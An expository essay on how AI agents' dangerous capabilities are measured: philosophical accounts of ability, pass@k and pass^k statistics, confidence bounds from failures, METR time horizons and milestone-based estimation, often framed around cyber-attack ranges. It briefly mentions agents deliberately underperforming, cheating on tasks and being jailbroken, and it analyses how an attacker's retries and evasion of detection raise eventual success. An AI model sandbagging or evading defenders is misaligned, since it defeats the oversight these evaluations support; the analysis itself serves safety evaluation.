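Anthony Kenny argued in 1976 that succeeding at something does not show that someone is able to do it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without being able to hit it. Kenny never knew how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time. He thought that even when he got it right, he was not able to spell it. Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that ability requires control.

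Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagrees that ability requires control. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in every 1,000 throws. He thinks most people would say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because Susie has no control over where the dart goes. If there is only a 50% chance that she throws, the chance that she hits the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it stays at 0.1%. Mandelkern argues that in ordinary cases like this, the probability that someone is able to do something equals the probability that they succeed given that they try.

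Mandelkern is talking about specific ability, and he agrees that hitting one bullseye does not show a generic ability to hit them. His disagreement with Kenny therefore matters less for AI evaluations than it first appears to. On his view, the 75% from the example is the chance that the agent is able to do the task on its next run. But a regulator who asks whether the agent is "capable" is usually asking about generic ability, which one lucky run cannot establish.

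Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is the most serious for AI. He imagined being offered red sweets when he had a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they reminded him of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he was unable to choose to, so he lacked the ability even though the conditional was true. A model could be in a similar position if training worked so well that it never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that training had removed the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value. An evaluator following their protocol would also get no result, because there would be no attempts to count.

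Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, offer a repair that Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt. On this "act conditional analysis", someone is able to do a thing if they would do it if they tried some practically available action. In one of Mandelkern's later examples, a lift has crossed wires, so the button for the third floor takes Susie to the second. She can reach the second floor, but only by trying to reach the third. Likewise, an agent might refuse to attack a network but carry out the same steps when someone presents them as maintenance. On this account, it could still be able to attack the network even though it would never try to.

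It is hard to say which actions are "practically available". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proposal does not explain why picking up a red sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's imagined person. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) argues that the proposal therefore fails to escape Lehrer's objection. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) finds that theories which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

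How we divide up the available actions can also change the answer. Mandelkern discusses Jim, who faces ten buttons and does not know which one turns on an autopilot. If the available action is "press a button", there is a 10% chance that Jim can turn on the autopilot. If "press button seven" is a separate action, and seven is the right button, he certainly can. For software agents, the finer division would undo much of the progress made since UNIFORM, because nearly every agent with a command line would again count as able to break into any network with an exploitable flaw.

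Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model performs it under given background conditions. An action that UNIFORM performs once in 10⁴⁷ runs is then hardly available. This makes capability depend partly on what a model is likely to do, which the conditional was supposed to set aside. That may be tolerable because evaluators can vary the conditions, and an action that is very unlikely with an ordinary prompt may become likely with a jailbreak. But the theory sets no cut-off, so someone still has to decide how unlikely an action must be to count as unavailable.

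### Applying the definition to hazardous tasks

Harding and Sharadin accept that the required degree of reliability depends on the ability. For some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, they say that any situation in which the model uses them may be a concern. Similarly, if an agent steals a company's data through a lucky guess, the company has still lost its data. A low success rate can therefore matter a great deal when the harm is severe, especially if the agent can easily try again. UNIFORM remains harmless because its chance of success is too small for any feasible number of attempts to make a difference.

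The requirement to exclude coincidence also needs care. An agent that has memorised a published solution to a cyber range has not shown that it can attack unfamiliar networks. But if many real networks have the same flaw in the same place, the memorised solution could work on them. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by recognising abilities specific to one deployment environment. Kevin may be useful to an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised, even though he can't detect forgeries in general.

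If a perfect content filter blocks every harmful output, the model and filter together lack the ability to produce one, but the model itself still has the generic ability. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a vase wrapped in thick packaging. People who could normally break the vase keep their generic ability to do so, although they can't break it while it is wrapped. For a hazardous capability, the practical question is how easily someone could remove the filter.

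The behavioural test for trying was designed for single answers, and Harding and Sharadin leave extending it to agents for later work. Comparing exact commands would not work for long tasks, because an agent may type different commands in two runs with identical inputs. A better test would compare what the agent pursues. Evaluators could move the target file to another machine and see whether the agent looks for it there, then change the name of the fictional company and check whether the agent continues as before.

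They would also need a rule for runs that the agent starts but abandons partway. In the example of 100 runs, suppose that 20 of the 60 refusals came only after the agent had made several attempts and got stuck. Counting those runs as failed attempts would lower the success rate given trying from 75% to 50% (30/60). Deliberate underperformance makes runs even harder to classify, because the agent may appear to be trying.

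Discarding outputs that change when the wording changes can also discard genuine failures. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability, points out that modern AI systems are often very sensitive to small changes in their input, even changes not designed to mislead them. A model that is trying to add correctly may still answer 67 to one wording and 56 to another, and the test would treat both wrong answers as non-attempts. The test is less likely to discard correct answers, because they tend to agree with each other, so it could make a fragile model look more capable than it is.

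*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) avoids this by treating robustness as part of the capability. A model has a capability only if its average performance stays significantly above a baseline, even with minor changes to the question and prompt. Failures caused by such changes then count against the model. The drawback is that refusals would too, so a model that usually refuses could appear to lack a hazardous capability unless the evaluator chose prompts it wouldn't refuse.

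Some definitions of capability leave out trying. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and it avoids inferring unobserved mental states such as intent. This definition is simpler, though Harding and Sharadin's notion of trying assumes little enough about an agent's mind that it need not conflict with such caution. But even with a stated protocol, someone must decide whether to count the 60 refusals as failures, discard them, or change the protocol until the agent stops refusing.

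Some of Harding and Sharadin's proposals have been easier to adopt than others. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws on their work when it asks evaluators to specify exactly which system they tested and under what background conditions. But none of the framework's seven main headings is about whether the system was trying.

Checking whether the agent was trying would probably change little about Claude Mythos Preview's April result on "The Last Ones". The seven unfinished runs got more than halfway on average, which would be hard to explain unless the agent was generally pursuing the attack. If all seven were genuine attempts, there are no runs to discard, and the success rate given trying is the same as the overall rate, 30%. However, the definition lets evaluators use the conditions in which the agent does best, so a higher success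 rate with a larger token budget would count as evidence that the agent is capable.

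## How often must an agent succeed to count as capable?

Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated success rate of 30% on "The Last Ones". Whether that is enough to call it capable depends on what the user needs. An attacker who can start ten runs and needs only one to work is in a much better position than one who gets a single chance.

### One success in k runs, or k successes in a row

Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, covers the first case. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each has the same success rate *p*, then:

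pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With one run, both equal *p*. The gap between them widens quickly as *k* grows, as the figures for a 30% success rate show.

| Number of runs | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k scores the best of *k* attempts, as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests picked the best of 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the researchers picked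 the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

Pass@k is a realistic measure only when somebody can recognise a success. An agent that breaks into a network can usually tell whether it succeeded by checking whether it has the files. Someone with 100 written plans for a difficult laboratory procedure can't easily tell which one is right, so pass@100 would exaggerate how useful the model is to that person.

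*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. A company needs such an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Some attacks also require repeated success. If an attacker has to break into five equally difficult systems in one night, an agent with a 30% success rate on each would manage it about once in 400 nights.

The choice of measure also affects which test settings work best, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Evaluators who tune an agent for its first attempt may therefore underestimate what it could do in 100 attempts.

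A pass@k score means little without the number of attempts. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. If all 22 were equally hard, an agent with three attempts at each would need a success rate of about 55% per attempt to solve 20 of them, while an agent with ten attempts would need only about 21%.

### How much ten runs can establish

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k from the runs they have. For *c* successes in *n* runs, Chen and colleagues use this estimator, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*:

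pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs, picked from the *n* runs, that contain at least one success. There are 120 ways to pick three runs out of ten. If three of the ten runs succeeded, 35 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. Only one group contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%.

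Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate of 30% straight into the first pair of formulas, which would give 65.7% and 2.7%, produces biased estimates. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator runs it twice. Both runs fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. Using the observed rate directly gives pass@2 estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which average 62.5% when weighted by how often each case occurs. The estimator above gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

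An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but any single estimate can be far off. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, every group of eight of those runs includes a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%, but this does not mean that eight new attempts are certain to include a success.

If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. An agent at the lower end would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and an agent at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5%. The uncertainty carries over to the other measures. For example, pass@3 is about 19% at a success rate of 7% and about 96% at a rate of 65%.

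A regulator with a 50% threshold would have cleared the April version of Mythos Preview and flagged the May version, but should be wary of such small samples. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 50% gets three or fewer successes in about 17% of ten-run tests. The interval for the six successes in May, 26% to 88%, overlaps heavily with the April interval, so the results are consistent with either an improvement between the checkpoints or no change. If AISI had seen 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would have been about 21% to 40%, and the regulator could have been fairly confident that the rate was below half.

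Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about an agent's true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the Zero Energy range, which gives a confidence interval of about 74% to 100%. An agent that fails one run in five on average would still succeed in all 12 about 7% of the time. The small number of runs and the differences between the simulation and real networks are both reasons to be careful with the word "reliably".

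### Averages over tasks

Most evaluations report an average success rate over many tasks, which hides an important difference between agents. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same 50% average as one with a 50% chance on every task.

| | Always solves half, never the rest | 50% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
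| Pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |

More attempts don't help the first agent, but the second will solve almost every task if someone keeps restarting it. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by running each task several times and calculating pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this as the correct order and notes that applying the formulas to the pooled average generally produces a different quantity.

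Real agents fall between the two patterns. If Codex had been equally likely to solve each of the 164 programming problems, at 28.8% per attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts each, instead of 70.2%. Chen and colleagues show three example problems, which Codex solved on 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. It has about a 39% chance of solving the hardest one at least once in 100 attempts.

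More recent results show a similar spread. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single attempts. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have passed about 5% of the tasks in all eight runs. Instead, it passed 44% in all eight and 13% in none. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks in all eight runs and Kimi K3 passed almost none. So GLM-5.2 has a group of tasks it can be counted on to do, while Kimi K3 seems to have hardly any.

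The gap between the measures can be very large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest score of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20, so the ranking depends on the measure. The pass^20 figures are probably a little too high, because the benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. An agent that solves a task in 19 of 20 runs therefore scores 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, on that task, even though it failed once.

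These are office tasks, and the results may differ for cyber attacks. If hazardous tasks followed the first pattern, that would be reassuring about the tasks the agent has failed many times and alarming about the others. If they followed the second, a low score on one attempt would offer hardly any reassurance.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

The right value of *k* depends on the threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Money may limit the number of attempts. A run of "The Last Ones" with an Opus model costs about $85. At that price, an attacker whose agent succeeds in 1% of runs would spend about $8,500 on average to get one success, which is not much for a criminal group that expects a large ransom.

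In a real attack, the limit is more likely to be detection. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good, and that otherwise the attacker can try as often as they like. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker eventually succeeds. The first attempt either works, with probability *p*, or fails without anyone noticing, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), in which case the attacker is back where they started:

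*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*q*

Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

| Chance that a failure is detected | Eventual success if *p* = 1% | Eventual success if *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% |
| 100% | 1% | 30% |

An agent that succeeds once in 100 runs will eventually get in if nobody notices its failures, but has only about a 2% chance if defenders catch half of them. Detection is much less effective against the stronger agent, which often succeeds before anyone catches it. Because "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, its results can be used to estimate *p* for that network, but not *d*.

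A regulator can also use the formula to set a threshold for the success rate per run. To keep the chance of eventual success below 10%, that rate must be under about 5.3% if defenders detect half of all failures, 1.1% if they detect a tenth, and 0.11% if they detect one in a hundred. No single success rate separates safe agents from dangerous ones, and the rate that matters may be far below the 50% that evaluators often quote.

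*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual estimators of pass@k and pass^k are valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Evaluators ensure this by resetting the simulation between attempts, but nobody resets a real network. A failed attempt may make the next one harder by locking an account or prompting the owner to fix the flaw, or easier by leaving the attacker with a password or a map of the network.

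The formula also assumes that the agent has some chance of breaking into the target. An average success rate of 1% could mean a 1% chance against every network, or certain success against one network in 100 and none against the rest. The difference matters to an attacker who wants one particular company's data, because retrying helps only in the first case. An attacker who would accept any company's data could try 100 randomly chosen networks once each and have about a 63% chance of at least one success in either case.

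### Time horizons

A success rate only has meaning for a particular kind of task, and agents generally do worse on longer tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, therefore summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need to complete tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how METR calculates it. The original suite had 170 tasks, from choosing which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds, to programming projects of many hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR took a type of average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeeded. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, METR fitted a curve to the results:

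P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are fitted to the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. How steeply success falls as tasks get longer depends on β. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a smaller fraction if the curve is flatter.

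METR uses a 50% success rate for its headline results mainly because it is the easiest rate to estimate well. It also reports results at 80%, partly to check whether the choice of rate affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that it hardly did, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so models that sometimes succeeded at difficult tasks could not reliably do moderately long ones. The task suite was too small to measure horizons at rates such as 95%, where an agent may fail only one short task in twenty and a single faulty task can change the result substantially.

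An agent's horizon depends on the kind of work being tested. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The horizon also depends on which people are timed to measure a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. An agent's horizon on METR's suite, which is mostly software work, is therefore a poor guide to the length of cyber attack the agent could complete.

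### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% time horizon *h* is its half-life:

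P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If a long task were a chain of short ones, and failing any of them ruined the whole, doubling the length of the task would square the success rate. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may be unable to do two. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance of getting through Tuesday's would have only a 25% chance of getting through both.

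Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³, or roughly 50%, chance of completing all three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

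Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The table compares Ord's model with a METR-style curve through the two measured points.

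| Human time for the task | Success rate with a constant failure rate | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than its half-life would suggest, and more reliable on long ones. It fails too often to be given half-hour jobs without someone checking the results. But for a hazardous task that would take a person two days, the half-life model would underestimate the danger by a factor of three. Even low success rates on long tasks often matter most in a threat model with many retries.

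One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because it has got past the confusing part. Ord came to accept this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted curves to METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change. The best-fitting curve for every model had a falling failure rate. Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. Given the wide gap between its horizons, he would have expected its failure rate to fall faster than other models', but it did not seem to.

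The other explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose Opus 4.5 never fails at half of the tasks of any given length, and fails at the other half at a constant rate, with a half-life of 37 minutes. Its success rate would then be about 80% on 27-minute tasks and about 50% on tasks of nearly five hours, which matches the measured horizons. Yet its failure rate would not drop during any task. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could have this effect.

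On this second explanation, a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks means that the agent nearly always succeeds at some of them and hardly ever at the others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve from METR's method can never rule out this explanation, because any such curve that could come from a falling failure rate could also come from a constant or rising one on tasks of mixed difficulty.

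Repeated runs can help separate the two. If the failure rate within each task is constant, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the success rate as much as doubling the task's length, however much the tasks differ. If the failure rate falls during a task, requiring two successes should lower the success rate more than doubling the length does. Zhao looked for this larger drop in METR's data and did not clearly find it for any model. For the five leading models in the original data, the drop was clearly smaller than from doubling the length, which suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human time.

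Zhao is rightly cautious about this result, which assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. In METR's newer data, the result disappears for all ten leading models if one uses only the tasks that people were actually timed on. Even so, the wide gap between the two horizons does not show that agents become steadier as they work.

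Other evidence also points to large differences between tasks. Zhao cites a finding that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent given the task's length. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten. Zhao explains that this is because success on a task of typical difficulty for its length differs from average success over all tasks of that length. A rule that required added safeguards at some 80% horizon would have to specify which of the two measures applies.

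### How solid are the Opus 4.5 figures?

Part of the gap may come from the measurement. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and METR attributed the high upper end to limited data. In the January note on the method's limits, one of its developers admits having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) later raised that number to 31 in a suite of 228 tasks, which narrowed the intervals for recent models.

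The fitting method also widened the gap. METR's formula had included a penalty on steep curves, a common way to avoid fitting noise. In March 2026, METR reported that the penalty had made all the curves slightly too flat. This had generally lowered the 80% horizons and, for strong models, raised the 50% horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared several ways to fit the data. They found that predictions on tasks left out of the fit were better when all models shared the same steepness. If the steepness is shared, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. The unusually wide gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.5 would then be mostly noise.

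They also found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time were almost equally hard for AI models. The 27-minute horizon falls in this range, so a few more or fewer successes could move it by many minutes without much change in what the agent can do. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Longer or shorter extrapolations are even worse. Ord notes that METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Cheating by agents can also distort horizons, which a better curve would not fix.

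### Reliability as a separate property

Some researchers think how often an agent succeeds should be treated separately from how dependable it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide dependability into four parts. Consistency is about whether the agent does the same thing when someone repeats the task. Robustness is about whether it copes with faults and changes of wording. Predictability is about whether it recognises when it is likely to fail, and safety is about how bad its failures are.

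Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p̂* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p̂* is the observed success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, which never failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, would both score 1. Mythos Preview's April result on "The Last Ones" would score 0.16. The measure is deliberately independent of capability, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent is safe or dangerous.

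The details of such formulas matter. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, attributes a different version to Rabanser and colleagues, apparently from an earlier draft that contained a mistake. With five runs per task, that version gives a score of about −0.25 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded once or four times.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Newer models were much more accurate but only a little more reliable overall. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach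 a problem. Many models handled technical faults well but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

The study uses only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and the customer-service benchmark had just 26 tasks left after faulty ones were removed. The newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether the GPT-6 models' perfect record on Zero Energy is part of a wider improvement. An agent that succeeds every time is also consistent, so the distinction between capability and reliability matters less on tasks that models have fully mastered.

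For ordinary customers, low reliability is a reason not to let an agent work alone. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent which completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. An attacker can also supervise an agent, and one who stops the bad runs and starts again needs only a success rate above zero and enough undetected attempts.

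Predictability may be more valuable to an attacker than consistency. An agent that recognises when it is about to fail can stop before it sets off an alarm, which lowers the chance of detection without raising the success rate. In the retry formula, if an agent succeeds in 1% of runs, reducing the share of its failures that are detected from half to a tenth raises its chance of eventual success from 2% to 9%. Recent models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general-assistant tasks.

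## What do repeated failures show?

One complete run of "The Last Ones" was enough to show that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out the attack. No number of failed runs would have ruled this out, because an agent that succeeds once in a thousand runs will usually fail all of its first hundred. Failures can only set an upper limit on the success rate, and that limit is high with the number of runs evaluators can usually do.

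### The bound from zero successes

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. An agent with a higher success rate would fail all ten less than 5% of the time. The intervals given earlier for Mythos Preview split the 5% between both ends, but here the lower end is zero, so the full 5% goes to the upper end.

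For larger *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three | Chance that an agent with a 1% success rate fails this often in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
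| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Evaluators who see an agent fail ten runs out of ten can't tell whether it never succeeds or succeeds in 1% of runs. But if it succeeds in 1% of runs, someone who ran it 1,000 times would almost certainly get at least one success.

Evaluators need 299 failures in a row to bound the success rate below 1%. At $85 per run, that would cost about $25,000 on "The Last Ones", and a bound ten times lower would cost about ten times as much. Such low rates can matter. Showing that the success rate is below the 1.1% limit from the retry formula, for defenders who detect a tenth of failures, would take about 270 straight failures, and the 0.11% limit would take about 2,700.

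GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the Zero Energy range. If it had failed 12 runs, the number GPT-6.2 Astra completed, Sol's true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

A best guess at the success rate differs from the bound. After ten failures, an evaluator who started with no opinion about the rate would guess (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. One who also knows that the agent fails at much easier tasks would reasonably guess lower.

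The derivation assumes independent runs under fixed conditions. If an outage ruins every run started on the same afternoon, the runs are not independent, and fifty such failures provide little more evidence than one. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the scaffold cuts off long outputs, and a password the agent needs is always in the missing part. Then 299 failures show that the success rate with that scaffold is below 1%, but an attacker who repairs the scaffold may succeed immediately. The failures also don't rule out success with a larger budget, after further training, or by an agent that was failing on purpose.

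Pooling runs from different tasks has a similar drawback. If an agent fails all ten runs at each of 30 tasks, the 300 failures bound its average success rate over those tasks below 1%. But each task has only ten failures, so the bound for any single task is still 26%.

### Milestones

Evaluators can learn more from the same budget if they divide the task into parts. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for evaluating abilities that agents rarely show. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

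In the milestone method, evaluators choose subtasks M₁ to Mₙ that the agent must complete in order. The success rate for the whole task is then a product:

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

To estimate each factor, they start the agent with the earlier milestones already complete and count how often it reaches the next one. The starting state can come from a human-written solution or from one of the agent's own successful runs.

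Suppose a task has three milestones of equal length, and the agent completes each in 10% of attempts. Its overall success rate is then 1 in 1,000, and 100 full runs will probably contain no successes. If evaluators instead run 100 attempts at each milestone, which take about as long in total, they can expect around ten successes at each. The typical error in the estimated overall success rate falls from 0.32 percentage points to 0.05. Reliability engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation, which *SCARCE* (2026) explains as breaking an extreme probability into a product of moderate ones.

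Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks that involved running commands, writing Python code and solving logic or maths problems. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers compared 100 full runs of each task with 100 attempts at each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the true success rate was outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task.

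Højmark and colleagues then counted a run as a success whenever the final answer was right, which is closer to what matters in practice. The milestone estimates were now consistently too low, and the interval missed the true rate for seven of the ten tasks, because the agents had often reached the answer by a route that the milestones didn't allow for. The tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which favours the method. The researchers therefore expect larger errors in complex work such as debugging a big program, where there are many reasonable places to start.

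### Help from an expert

If an agent never gets past some milestone, the product is zero and the method gives no useful estimate. Phuong and colleagues meant their second method, expert best-of-N, for this case. At each step, evaluators sample *N* continuations from the model and sort them from most to least probable. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th continuation, that step gets a factor of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimated success rate is the product of these factors over all the steps.

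The reasoning comes from information theory. The factors add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as probabilities, and choosing number *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help from the expert. An agent that needs less help should be closer to succeeding alone.

Expert best-of-N can underestimate an agent's success rate because it lowers the estimate for help the agent did not need. If an agent always makes good progress by itself and the expert accepts its first suggestion at each of ten steps, the method estimates a success rate of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, when the true rate is 100%. Højmark and colleagues attribute this error to the weights by comparing the method with importance sampling. In that technique, statisticians draw samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then weight each result by its true probability divided by its probability in the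 sampling distribution. When nearly every continuation makes progress, the correct weight is close to 1, but expert best-of-N never assigns a weight above 1/2.

On the ten tasks, the method's estimates were always too low and had little relation to the actual success rates. The method can still uncover behaviour that an agent would hardly ever show unaided, because an expert can steer the agent towards it, but someone has to read many continuations at every step.

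Both methods underestimate how often an agent succeeds, which makes it look safer than it is, so a low estimate from either is poor evidence that the agent can't do the task. Højmark and colleagues could also check the estimates only on tasks whose success rates were high enough to measure with 100 full runs, whereas the methods are meant for rates too low to measure that way. They suggest borrowing better techniques from the study of rare events in other sciences.

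### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A failed test can also show how close the model came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast what a model will do when it receives far more prompts than anyone could test.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that an output sampled in response to it shows a given behaviour. A model may refuse a request nearly every time and still comply once in 10,000 samples. Evaluators can calculate the probability of a particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the text to appear in a sample.

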